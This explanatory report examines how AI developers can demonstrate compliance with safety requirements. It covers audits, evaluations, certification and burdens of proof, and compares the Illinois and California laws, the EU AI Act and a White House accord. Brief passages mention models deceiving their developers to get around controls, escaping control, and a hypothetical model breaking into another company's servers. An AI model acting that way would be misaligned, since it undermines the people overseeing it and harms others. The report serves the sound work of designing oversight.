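# Third-party audits and other ways to show that an AI developer meets safety requirements

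## What it takes to show that an AI developer meets a safety requirement

AI developers increasingly work under safety requirements, which are duties to keep the risks of their models within certain bounds. These duties may come from a law, a contract or the company's own published policy. In the United States, politicians and AI executives have recently turned to independent auditors to judge whether developers meet these requirements. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of AI evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). On September 29, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls. The accord commits each company to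 work with an external auditor or evaluator, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains.

A developer can also offer evidence other than an audit, such as its own test results, a written argument that the model is safe, findings from a government laboratory or a record of past incidents. Lawmakers have to decide whether to accept such evidence alongside an audit, in place of one, or not at all. This decision is hard to discuss because the terms are used loosely. For example, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for related practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems, although these involve quite different work.

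### The parts of a compliance judgement

Standards organisations developed most of the necessary concepts for manufactured goods, long before anyone applied them to AI. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary issued by two international standards bodies, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and adds that the process can also end in a finding that they are not. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, breaks the process into steps. Someone states a requirement, someone gathers evidence by testing, inspecting or auditing, and someone reviews that evidence and decides whether it shows that the product meets the requirement. If it does, someone issues an attestation, a formal statement that buyers and regulators can rely on. Periodic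 rechecking, called surveillance, keeps the attestation valid.

An AI developer usually makes a claim about its model before any outsider examines the model. Suppose a law forbids the release of a model that gives an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer claims that its model gives no such help, and offers as evidence a trial in which amateurs attempted related laboratory tasks with and without the model. A specialist assesses whether the tasks were hard enough and the trial large enough to support the claim. A regulator, a court, a customer or the company's own board then decides what to do. One organisation can fill all of these roles, as a developer does when it tests its model, interprets the results and approves the release.

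Carnahan and Phelps insist that a test does not include an attestation. A test result is a fact about the model, and someone still has to say which results would be unacceptable. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence in a post on the forum LessWrong. Staff generate facts when they probe a model for dangerous capabilities, and reviewers analyse evidence when they read a company's risk report and judge its reasoning. Buck suspects that outsiders need to generate only a small share of the facts that matter in a risk assessment, with the company reporting the rest. If that is right, auditors will work mostly from material that the developer produced, so audits will depend on developers' own evidence as well as being an alternative to it.

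How much of this material a developer has depends on how it built its model. Two invented companies, Large and Small, illustrate the difference. Large has annual revenue of $5 billion and trains its own frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model close to the best in existence. It does not publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Small has annual revenue of $10 million and started from open weights, which another company had published for anyone to use. It trained them further and now sells the resulting model, which is also capable.

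Large can show an assessor the whole history of its model, from the training data to the minutes of the meeting that approved release, while Small can show only what it did after downloading its model. This limits how credible an audit of Small can be, even if Small is honest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

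### Who does the assessing

Discussions of AI oversight often use the terms first-party, second-party and third-party, which have two incompatible sets of definitions. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an assessment is first-party if the organisation that provides the product carries it out, or if a consultant does so on the provider's behalf and under its control. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product and is typically a buyer, although the standard also lists regulators that protect consumers. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

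In *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, "first-party" means in-house, "second-party" means contracted, and "third-party" means independent. This usage is common among AI researchers. If Large pays an outside firm to audit it, the firm is a third party under the ISO/IEC definitions as long as Large does not control it, but a second party under the researchers' definitions because it is under contract. A regulator that tests Large's model is a second party under the ISO/IEC definitions and a third party under the researchers'. When a "third party" is said to have checked a model, it therefore helps to know who paid for the work and who controlled it.

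An audit must be independent of the developer, and payment is one of the things that can erode that independence. Jefferson Public Radio reported that California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised this worry about evaluators who sign contracts with the companies they evaluate.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessors whom developers bring in to supplement their own staff, for example to design a test in a specialised field or to add capacity during busy periods. This work can be valuable, but it isn't an audit, because the assessors are mainly helping the developer assess its own model rather than checking its claims.

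### Evaluation, verification, audit and certification

An evaluation is a test or study of what a model or a safeguard does. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs an evaluation when it measures whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. An audit may use the result, but the result alone is not a finding that the developer has met a requirement.

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a figure for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If a developer reports such a figure, a verifier can compare it with records of the developer's training runs and the hardware they used. Brundage and colleagues point out that verifying a trivial claim, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system", achieves little. They want auditors to measure companies against outside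 standards as well as the companies' own claims.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary uses "verification" for claims about past events or results already obtained, and "validation" for claims about future use. Validation confirms only that a claim is plausible. An outsider can verify that a developer ran a particular test in March, but the claim that a model will not cause serious harm when millions of people use it is a prediction, which an assessor can at most find well or poorly supported.

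An audit is an examination in which a party independent of the developer, with access to non-public information, states whether the developer meets set criteria. The ISO/IEC definition is broader and doesn't require confidential access, but it does require fixed criteria before the audit starts, so that the auditor knows which information to collect. METR, a nonprofit that studies frontier models, did this kind of work when it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage. Buck classes that review as evidence analysis, with conclusions that rested partly on company information that outsiders could not see.

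Certification is an attestation by a third party. For example, an auditor may examine Large's procedures for protecting data and find them satisfactory, and a certification body may then issue a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The certificate covers how Large manages information security, but not how the model responds to a request for malware. ISO/IEC calls a formal statement by the developer itself a declaration. A self-declaration in AI law is such a statement, and the developer can be held liable for it.

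### Documents, conduct and safety

A safety requirement may be that a document exists, that the developer keeps the commitments in it, or that the model is safe enough. People easily mistake one kind of requirement for another, which causes a good deal of confusion about audits.

Suppose a law requires Large to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will look for and how it will respond to them. One reader can check that the framework exists and covers the listed topics, perhaps in an afternoon. If the framework promises a test of hacking ability before every release, an assessor needs release dates, test logs, approval records and probably interviews with staff to find out whether Large keeps the promise. Finding out whether the released model gives attackers a dangerous amount of help is a separate task, which requires tests that measure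 this help and an agreed limit on how much is tolerable.

A published framework is poor evidence of whether a company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies adhere to the frameworks they have published, and proposes that outsiders check. Even full compliance does not establish safety. Large could run every promised test on time and still release a dangerous model, because the framework named the wrong tests or set the limits too high. Large's compliance shows that its model is safe enough only if following the framework is sufficient for safety and the tests measure what Large thinks they measure. The paper on compliance reviews leaves the adequacy of a framework to a separate kind of review. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably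 measure what assessors want to measure.

Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the problem with a coffee pot. If a standard covers only the cord and not the heating element, even careful laboratory tests of the cord will not give confidence that the pot is electrically safe.

Evidence that a model is safe also doesn't establish how its developer behaved. Small might have a harmless model but no framework, and Large might have skipped its promised tests and released a safe model by luck. A regulator who has only reassuring test results for a model therefore knows little about whether the developer kept its promises, and has little reason to expect the next model to be as safe. Evidence about conduct is still some evidence about safety, because a developer that tests carefully is probably less likely to release something dangerous than one that doesn't. How much less likely depends on the quality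 of the framework, which an assessor of conduct may never have examined.

Under the White House accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection mechanisms operate as intended, but the accord sets no detailed technical standard for what the auditor must test, as the National Law Review notes. A favourable report would not show whether the intended controls were strong enough, yet many newspaper readers would take "Large passes its safety audit" to mean that the model is safe. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors have a mandate to check.

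Carnahan and Phelps recommend that, where possible, requirements specify the result to be achieved. A standard for a water pipe, for example, should set the pressure that the pipe must withstand, with a test method, and leave the choice of material to the manufacturer. There is no agreed test of this kind for the safety of a frontier AI model. That is probably one reason why so many requirements concern developers' documents and conduct, which an outsider can at least check.

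### Four rules on what counts as proof

Once a requirement is in place, the lawmaker must decide what counts as proof that a developer meets it. Four rules cover most of the options.

Rules for showing compliance differ on whether an audit is necessary and whether a favourable one is enough. Under an **audit-only rule**, a developer can show compliance only through an independent audit. Under an **audit-or-equivalent rule**, the developer can instead use another method that gives comparable confidence. An **audit-plus rule** requires an audit but treats it as one piece of evidence among several. Under an **optional-audit rule**, the developer does not need an audit, but having one carries some legal or commercial weight.

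| Rule | Does the developer need an audit? | Does a favourable audit settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit-only | Yes | Yes |
| Audit-or-equivalent | No, if it has an equivalent | Yes |
| Audit-plus | Yes | No |
| Optional-audit | No | No, but it helps |

Other fields have roughly similar arrangements, although the examples in Carnahan and Phelps involve laboratory tests and product certificates more than audits. A company that sells radio transmitters in the United States cannot rely on its own measurements and must have the transmitters certified by a private body that the Federal Communications Commission has approved. World Trade Organization rules encourage a country to accept another member's conformity assessments if it is satisfied that they offer assurance equivalent to its own. For children's products, US law combines compulsory independent testing with penalties, market surveillance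 and recalls. ENERGY STAR, the US label for efficient appliances, relies on independent certification, but manufacturers join voluntarily to get the label.

Suppose Small has no audit but has an excellent result from a government test of its model. Under an audit-only or audit-plus rule, Small is non-compliant despite that result. Under an audit-or-equivalent rule, the result might suffice, depending on who judges equivalence and how strictly. Now suppose Large has a favourable audit from January, but in March its model breaks into another company's servers. If the audit is conclusive, Large remains formally compliant until somebody reopens the finding. Under an audit-plus rule, the regulator can weigh the break-in against the audit immediately.

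A lawmaker could set different rules for a developer's conduct and for the safety of its model. The law could require an audit as the sole proof of conduct, because an auditor with access to internal records has an advantage in checking it. It could then require several kinds of evidence that the model is safe.

### Burden of proof and presumption of compliance

Evidence about AI risk is often inconclusive, so it matters who has the burden of proof. If a developer must demonstrate safety before release, inconclusive evidence keeps the model off the market, whereas if a regulator must demonstrate a breach, the developer can carry on. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* interprets the White House accord as placing the burden on developers, who must demonstrate that their processes for reducing risk are sound, while the auditor scrutinises that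 claim. The accord is voluntary, so this is not a legal burden.

Even organisations with no legal power face the same problem. Buck asks whether an assessor should mark a developer down for withholding information or make a best guess. A best guess lets a company with unusually bad practices benefit from keeping quiet. But an automatic bad mark doesn't reflect the assessor's real estimate of the risk, and the company can dismiss it as ignorance. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI developers on safety, initially rated Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little. Buck says some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

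A presumption of compliance is a legal rule that treats a developer as compliant once it has followed a named route, unless someone proves otherwise. An audit can have legal value without one. Brundage and colleagues expect that favourable audit evidence could help to clear a company in a lawsuit, where a court would weigh it with the other evidence. With a presumption, Large would only have to produce the audit report, and its opponent would then have to prove that Large had broken the rules. This shift in the burden of proof may decide the case, because the opponent will often lack the internal records that the auditor saw. The shift comes from the law, since an attestation of conformity provides no legal guarantee of its own, as ISO/IEC notes.

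The scope of the presumption matters as much as its strength. If auditors have examined only whether Large followed its framework, a presumption that it did so is reasonable. A presumption that Large has met a duty to make its model safe would treat evidence about its conduct as legal proof of safety, even though no one had examined whether the framework was good enough.

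## What current laws accept as proof

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The law's audit provisions give a favourable finding no special legal weight, and the state also collects other evidence. California and New York require no audit of these developers. In the European Union (EU), companies that make general-purpose models can choose among several ways to show compliance, none of which is an audit. The closest thing to an audit-only rule applies to certain high-risk products in the EU, including some biometric systems, but regulators can still act against such a product after an outside examiner has approved it.

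| Law | Does the developer need an audit? | Does a favourable audit settle the matter? | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, large frontier developers (from 2028) | Yes, every year | No | Audit-plus |
| California, frontier developers | No | No, but a court can consider it | Optional-audit |
| New York, frontier developers | No | It has no stated weight | None of the four |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | No | No | Audit-or-equivalent, with a code of practice in place of the audit |
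| EU, most stand-alone high-risk systems | No | It has no stated weight | None of the four, since developers check themselves |
| EU, some biometric systems | Yes, unless the developer fully applies recognised standards | Yes for entry to the market, but not afterwards | Audit-only at entry, where the developer has not applied the standards |

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it largely follows the earlier California and New York laws, apart from its audit requirement. That requirement applies to large frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Of Large and Small, only Large would need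 an audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

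From January 1, 2028, a company such as Large must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. With each new frontier model, Large must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part. The Act lets Large decide what level of capability counts as dangerous and what to do once a model reaches it. These duties concern documents and conduct, and the framework provisions set no maximum level of risk for a model.

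Each year, the auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties, explain any material departure from them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the standing of the senior staff responsible for those controls. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, disclose conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. If the auditor finds departures, the report must recommend improvements, but only to the company's policies and processes for ensuring compliance. The auditor need not consider whether the framework's thresholds are sensible.

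The Act requires the auditor to assess compliance with its section on frameworks and transparency. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, so the required audit is narrower than Levi and colleagues suggest when they describe it as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. The audit does cover incident handling indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to serious incidents, and the auditor checks whether the company follows its framework. An auditor who came across a late incident report might well mention it, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige the auditor to look for one.

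The audit provisions attach no legal consequence to a favourable report, so passing an audit creates no presumption of compliance. The law does say what satisfies some other requirements. For example, a developer counts as having published its transparency report if it puts the required information in a system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model. If the state sued Large, Large could offer its audit report as evidence, and the state could answer with evidence of its own.

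Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Levi and colleagues. These penalties are small for companies of this size. For Large, $1 million is 0.02% of its annual revenue of $5 billion. A developer that fails to have the audit done violates the Act, however strong its other evidence. The audit is therefore necessary but not sufficient, which makes this an audit-plus rule.

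The developer's own statements also count as evidence. Large may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A public claim of compliance works somewhat like a self-declaration, and a favourable audit would probably help Large show that it had reasonable grounds for the claim. Large must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

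Incident reports are the other main source of evidence. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, and members of the public can file reports too. But the Act defines these incidents narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Suppose Large's model breaks into another company's servers, causing $2 million in damage and no injuries. Unless the model also deceived Large in this way, Large would not have to report the break-in, though the Attorney General could still learn of it from the victim or the press.

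The state may not see everything in the audit report either. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions and keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected officials to obtain some full reports, since it exempted any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests. The auditor has a right to the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's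 premises and can restrict note-taking.

Illinois also allows a developer to comply through federal rules. The emergency management agency must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets certain conditions, and a developer that satisfies the designated rules counts as complying with the Illinois Act. One condition is that the federal rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a developer can change the law under which it is audited but cannot replace the audit with a government test or a safety case. A developer that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois Act.

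The federal route has no obvious use yet. Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation at the end of September 2026, according to Duball's article for the privacy association IAPP, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The federal government has a framework for evaluating AI models, which the White House reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August. But the White House declined to release it publicly, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the framework comes close to meeting the Illinois conditions.

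### California and New York

California's main law on frontier models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, enacted in 2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. Much of the Illinois Act resembles SB 53. An earlier version of SB 53 also required developers to undergo independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. In July 2026, an analysis for state legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), noted that several bills had proposed independent audits but that California had not enacted any such requirement.

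SB 53 has its own clause on federal equivalents, but it covers only incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that meets the federal requirements then satisfies California's reporting duty, but it must still publish a framework and follow it. Illinois adopted a similar mechanism, extended it to its entire Act and added the condition about audits.

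New York's law on frontier models requires no audit either, as Levi and colleagues point out. Both it and SB 53 rely on what developers publish and report, and penalize those that don't. A developer could commission an audit and show it to the authorities, but neither law states how much weight it would carry.

California addressed this question with SB 813, although the final law differs greatly from the original proposal. Under the 2025 draft, state-approved private organisations would have certified AI models, and the developer of a certified model would have received legal protection in lawsuits over harm the model caused. Certification would have been voluntary, but a company facing large claims for damages would have had a strong reason to seek it. Certification would also have given these organisations considerable power, because a mistaken certificate could have weakened the claims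 of people the model later harmed.

By June 2026 the bill had changed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a new state commission would have written standards at two levels. The minimum standard would have set out what an AI system needed to comply with California law, and the advanced standard would have identified systems that substantially exceeded that minimum and achieved demonstrable safety results. To apply the advanced standard, an independent verification organization would have judged, among other things, whether a system's risk was appropriate given its likely uses and the severity of possible harm. The Illinois audit does not require such a finding about safety itself.

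Governor Newsom approved the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, no longer includes the commission or the two levels of standards. An audit under the law now assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. The Government Operations Agency, a state department, has until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which must show expertise in assessing risk. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors.

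Under SB 813, developers don't have to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to operate in California, and a company that fails to meet a standard isn't liable for that reason alone. An audit under one of the law's standards has legal weight only in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where the fact that it took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

How much weight courts will give an audit is not yet clear. They can already consider relevant evidence, so the clause may change little in practice except to rule out an audit as a complete defence. The clause also mentions only that an audit was performed, not its result. An injured person could presumably use an unfavourable report against the company, just as the company could use a favourable one in its defence. These audits also cover internal controls, not the safety of a particular model. Suppose Large's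 model helped a criminal to attack a hospital. An audit might show that Large had carried out its usual tests, but the court would still need to know the results and whether Large should have acted on them.

The Government Operations Agency must also try to limit duplicate work by accepting reports that a company prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere, if those reports also meet California's requirements. A large developer might therefore be able to use its Illinois audit in California instead of paying for a second one. The agency must publish its criteria by the day the Illinois audit duty takes effect. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices but doesn't name any, so California's criteria could also influence how auditors work in Illinois.

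### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, meaning those with sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. The rules for general-purpose models matter most to frontier developers. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

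Articles 53 and 55 give developers three ways to show that they comply with these rules. A developer can follow an approved code of practice. Once a harmonised standard exists, the developer can follow that instead, and is then presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A developer that follows neither must show that it has "alternative adequate means" of complying, which the Commission assesses. This works like an audit-or-equivalent rule, with the code in place of the audit. An audit could form part of a developer's alternative means, but it has no special status.

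Under the code of practice published in July 2025, developers that sign the safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is more flexible than the Illinois rule, under which a company breaks the law if it fails to get an audit. The code also calls for an evaluation rather than an audit.

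The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The Commission can still request documents from the developer, test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. Developers can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025, but they then have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

For high-risk systems, Article 43 sets out two main procedures. Under internal control, the developer checks its own quality management and technical documentation and signs a declaration that the system conforms to the law. The other procedure counts as an audit in the sense used here. A notified body, which is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products, examines the developer's quality management and documentation and issues a certificate if it is satisfied.

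Most stand-alone high-risk systems need only internal control. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, can assess it without an outside auditor. The developer of a biometric system, such as software that identifies people from their faces, can choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, including when no such standards exist, it must use a notified body. When AI is part of a product that already has its own safety rules, such as a medical device, the developer follows the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

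A biometric system without harmonised standards therefore cannot enter the market without the certificate, whatever other evidence the company has. Once the system is on the market, authorities can consider other evidence. Under Article 82, they can require a company to fix or withdraw a system that complies with the Act if they find that it still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

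None of these high-risk procedures is compulsory yet. A law amending the AI Act took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Until then, there will be no record of how well the procedures work for AI.

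### Proposals for new rules

Some proposals would give legal weight to a developer's documents without requiring an audit. In February 2026, Illinois senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which has a name very similar to that of the law the state later enacted. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for critical harms caused by its frontier model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also meet the publication requirement by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by entering into a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A few published documents would have helped a developer more in court than an audit does under SB 813.

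Other proposals would make outside testing a condition of releasing a model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an essay of June 2026 that regulators should treat frontier models like aircraft. In the passages that the California committee quotes, he calls for qualified third parties to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and for authorities to block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards. A lawmaker could let a failed test stop a release and still treat a pass as only one piece of evidence among several.

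Anthropic published a more detailed proposal alongside the essay. Each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would see its latest risk report unredacted, have access to its most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would then publish a review stating whether the report was adequate and rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with any key claim. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, the evaluator would have to assess the risks independently. Readers could compare the report with the review, but someone would still have to decide what to do when the developer and the evaluator disagreed.

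California may go further than Illinois. In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout the training, development and deployment of models, according to the governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The main difference is that an Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while an auditor under the Californian proposal would check the company against standards set by the state. A favourable finding would therefore mean more in California if the state's standards were good.

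The panel recommended other measures alongside audits, according to CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California politics. These included shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, protecting more whistleblowers and requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. State officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, such as a model attacking a bank, even if the company had recently passed an audit. The proposal therefore seems to combine audits with other safeguards, as the Illinois rule does, but with stronger powers. The panel also suggested licensing auditors and considering whether the state should assign them to companies. The legislature would have to pass new laws to put most of these recommendations into effect.

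### The White House accord

At the federal level, the main commitment to audits is the voluntary White House accord, which executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that its controls work, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and must ensure that the company fixes any problems, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains.

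The accord is structured like a voluntary audit-plus rule, with the outside assessment as one of four layers of oversight. According to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, these steps are meant to give companies, customers and the public confidence in the technology. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the published descriptions of the accord mention no duty to share the findings with the government or the public. In Illinois, by comparison, anyone will be able to read at least a redacted report.

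The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also allows very different kinds of work. Large could hire a firm to examine whether its staff responded properly to every security alert over the past year, or to spend a week trying to get past the safeguards on one model. Both would produce useful evidence about controls, but only the first would show much about how the company routinely behaves.

NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism and does not settle who chooses the auditors. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop the standards it lacks. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". The text allows that the same steps could later become law.

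In December the companies and the administration set deadlines. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance with the accord by then.

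The statement describes the auditor's task as monitoring "model safety", whereas the accord refers to assessing whether controls work as intended. An auditor hired to do one may not be equipped to do the other. The timetable is also a problem, because if the companies use all the time they have allowed themselves, they will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are in place. Until then, an auditor can study how a company works but will have no agreed minimum to judge it against.

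## What an independent audit examines and what it can establish

An independent audit can establish fairly well what a developer did in the parts of the company that the auditor examined. It is weaker evidence that a model is safe, and weaker still about models the developer has built since. How much an audit can establish depends largely on the auditor's access, which can differ greatly between reviews that are all called audits. An auditor who spends three weeks sending prompts to a model learns far less than one who spends a year reading the company's internal records.

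There are few examples to learn from. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist, though they regarded METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as one of the first limited cases.

### Auditing compliance and auditing safety

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning these audits by the time *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* appeared in 2025. The paper divides the design of a review into several questions: who conducts it, what information the reviewer considers, how the reviewer judges compliance, what outsiders learn, what happens after a finding of noncompliance, and when the review takes place.

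The choice of auditor affects what an audit can find. Brundage and colleagues list law firms, accounting firms, security testers, specialist AI evaluators and government bodies as possible auditors. An accounting firm could trace whether the right people at Large approved each release, but it would probably struggle to tell whether the hacking tests were any good. An AI evaluator might be able to judge the tests but struggle to trace the approvals. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists.

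The reviewer needs interviews as well as records, because interviews can reveal whether staff treat the release checklist as a formality. Even with good evidence, the reviewer has to interpret the promises. Suppose Large promised to test every model for hacking ability before release, then trained one for another week after testing it. If the framework doesn't say which version to test, Large kept to the wording of its promise but may have defeated the purpose.

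Brundage and colleagues propose that the board, and in some cases the regulator, receive the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. If the developer has skipped tests, a review before release can delay the model instead of only recording the failure at the end of the year.

In a safety audit, the auditor judges whether the risk from a model is acceptably low. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come close to this. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated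 answers to such surveys.

This finding was about the quality of an argument. The risk might have been low even though Anthropic had failed to show it.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor and the developer first agree on the audit's scope. A narrow scope is cheaper, but it can produce a true finding that misleads readers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole company from one part of it. For example, a developer's public model might have excellent safeguards while its researchers use a more capable internal model with none. The public service might be secure while the model weights are on a weakly protected server, and a thief who took them could run the model without any of the safeguards. Components that are safe separately can also become dangerous together, such as when a developer connects a model to tools that let it act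 for hours without supervision. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen the scope if they find something worrying.

The audit's criteria state what evidence would be good enough. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI has no criteria that are both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. If criteria are too rigid, developers will work to satisfy the checklist even where it misses the real risks, and if they are too loose, developers can look for an auditor who interprets them generously. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and thresholds for success in advance, so that nobody can adjust the pass mark after seeing the results.

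The developer then gives the auditor access. It may supply company laptops or a room on its premises to guard against leaks, since model weights and training methods could be very valuable to a competitor or a hostile state. The developer could also use confidentiality to hide embarrassing material. When a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already provide.

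Once the auditor has access, it gathers evidence from documents, logs and staff, usually by sampling. Suppose Large approved 200 changes to its models last year and skipped the required safety review for 10 of them. An auditor who examines 10 approvals at random has nearly a 60% chance of missing every change that skipped review. That chance is higher if Large chooses the sample.

The auditor may also test the model, by repeating some of the developer's tests or designing new ones. Repeating a test can expose a developer that reported only its best results, but the test may still predict real-world behaviour poorly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows as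 evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents, because each addition makes the results vary more.

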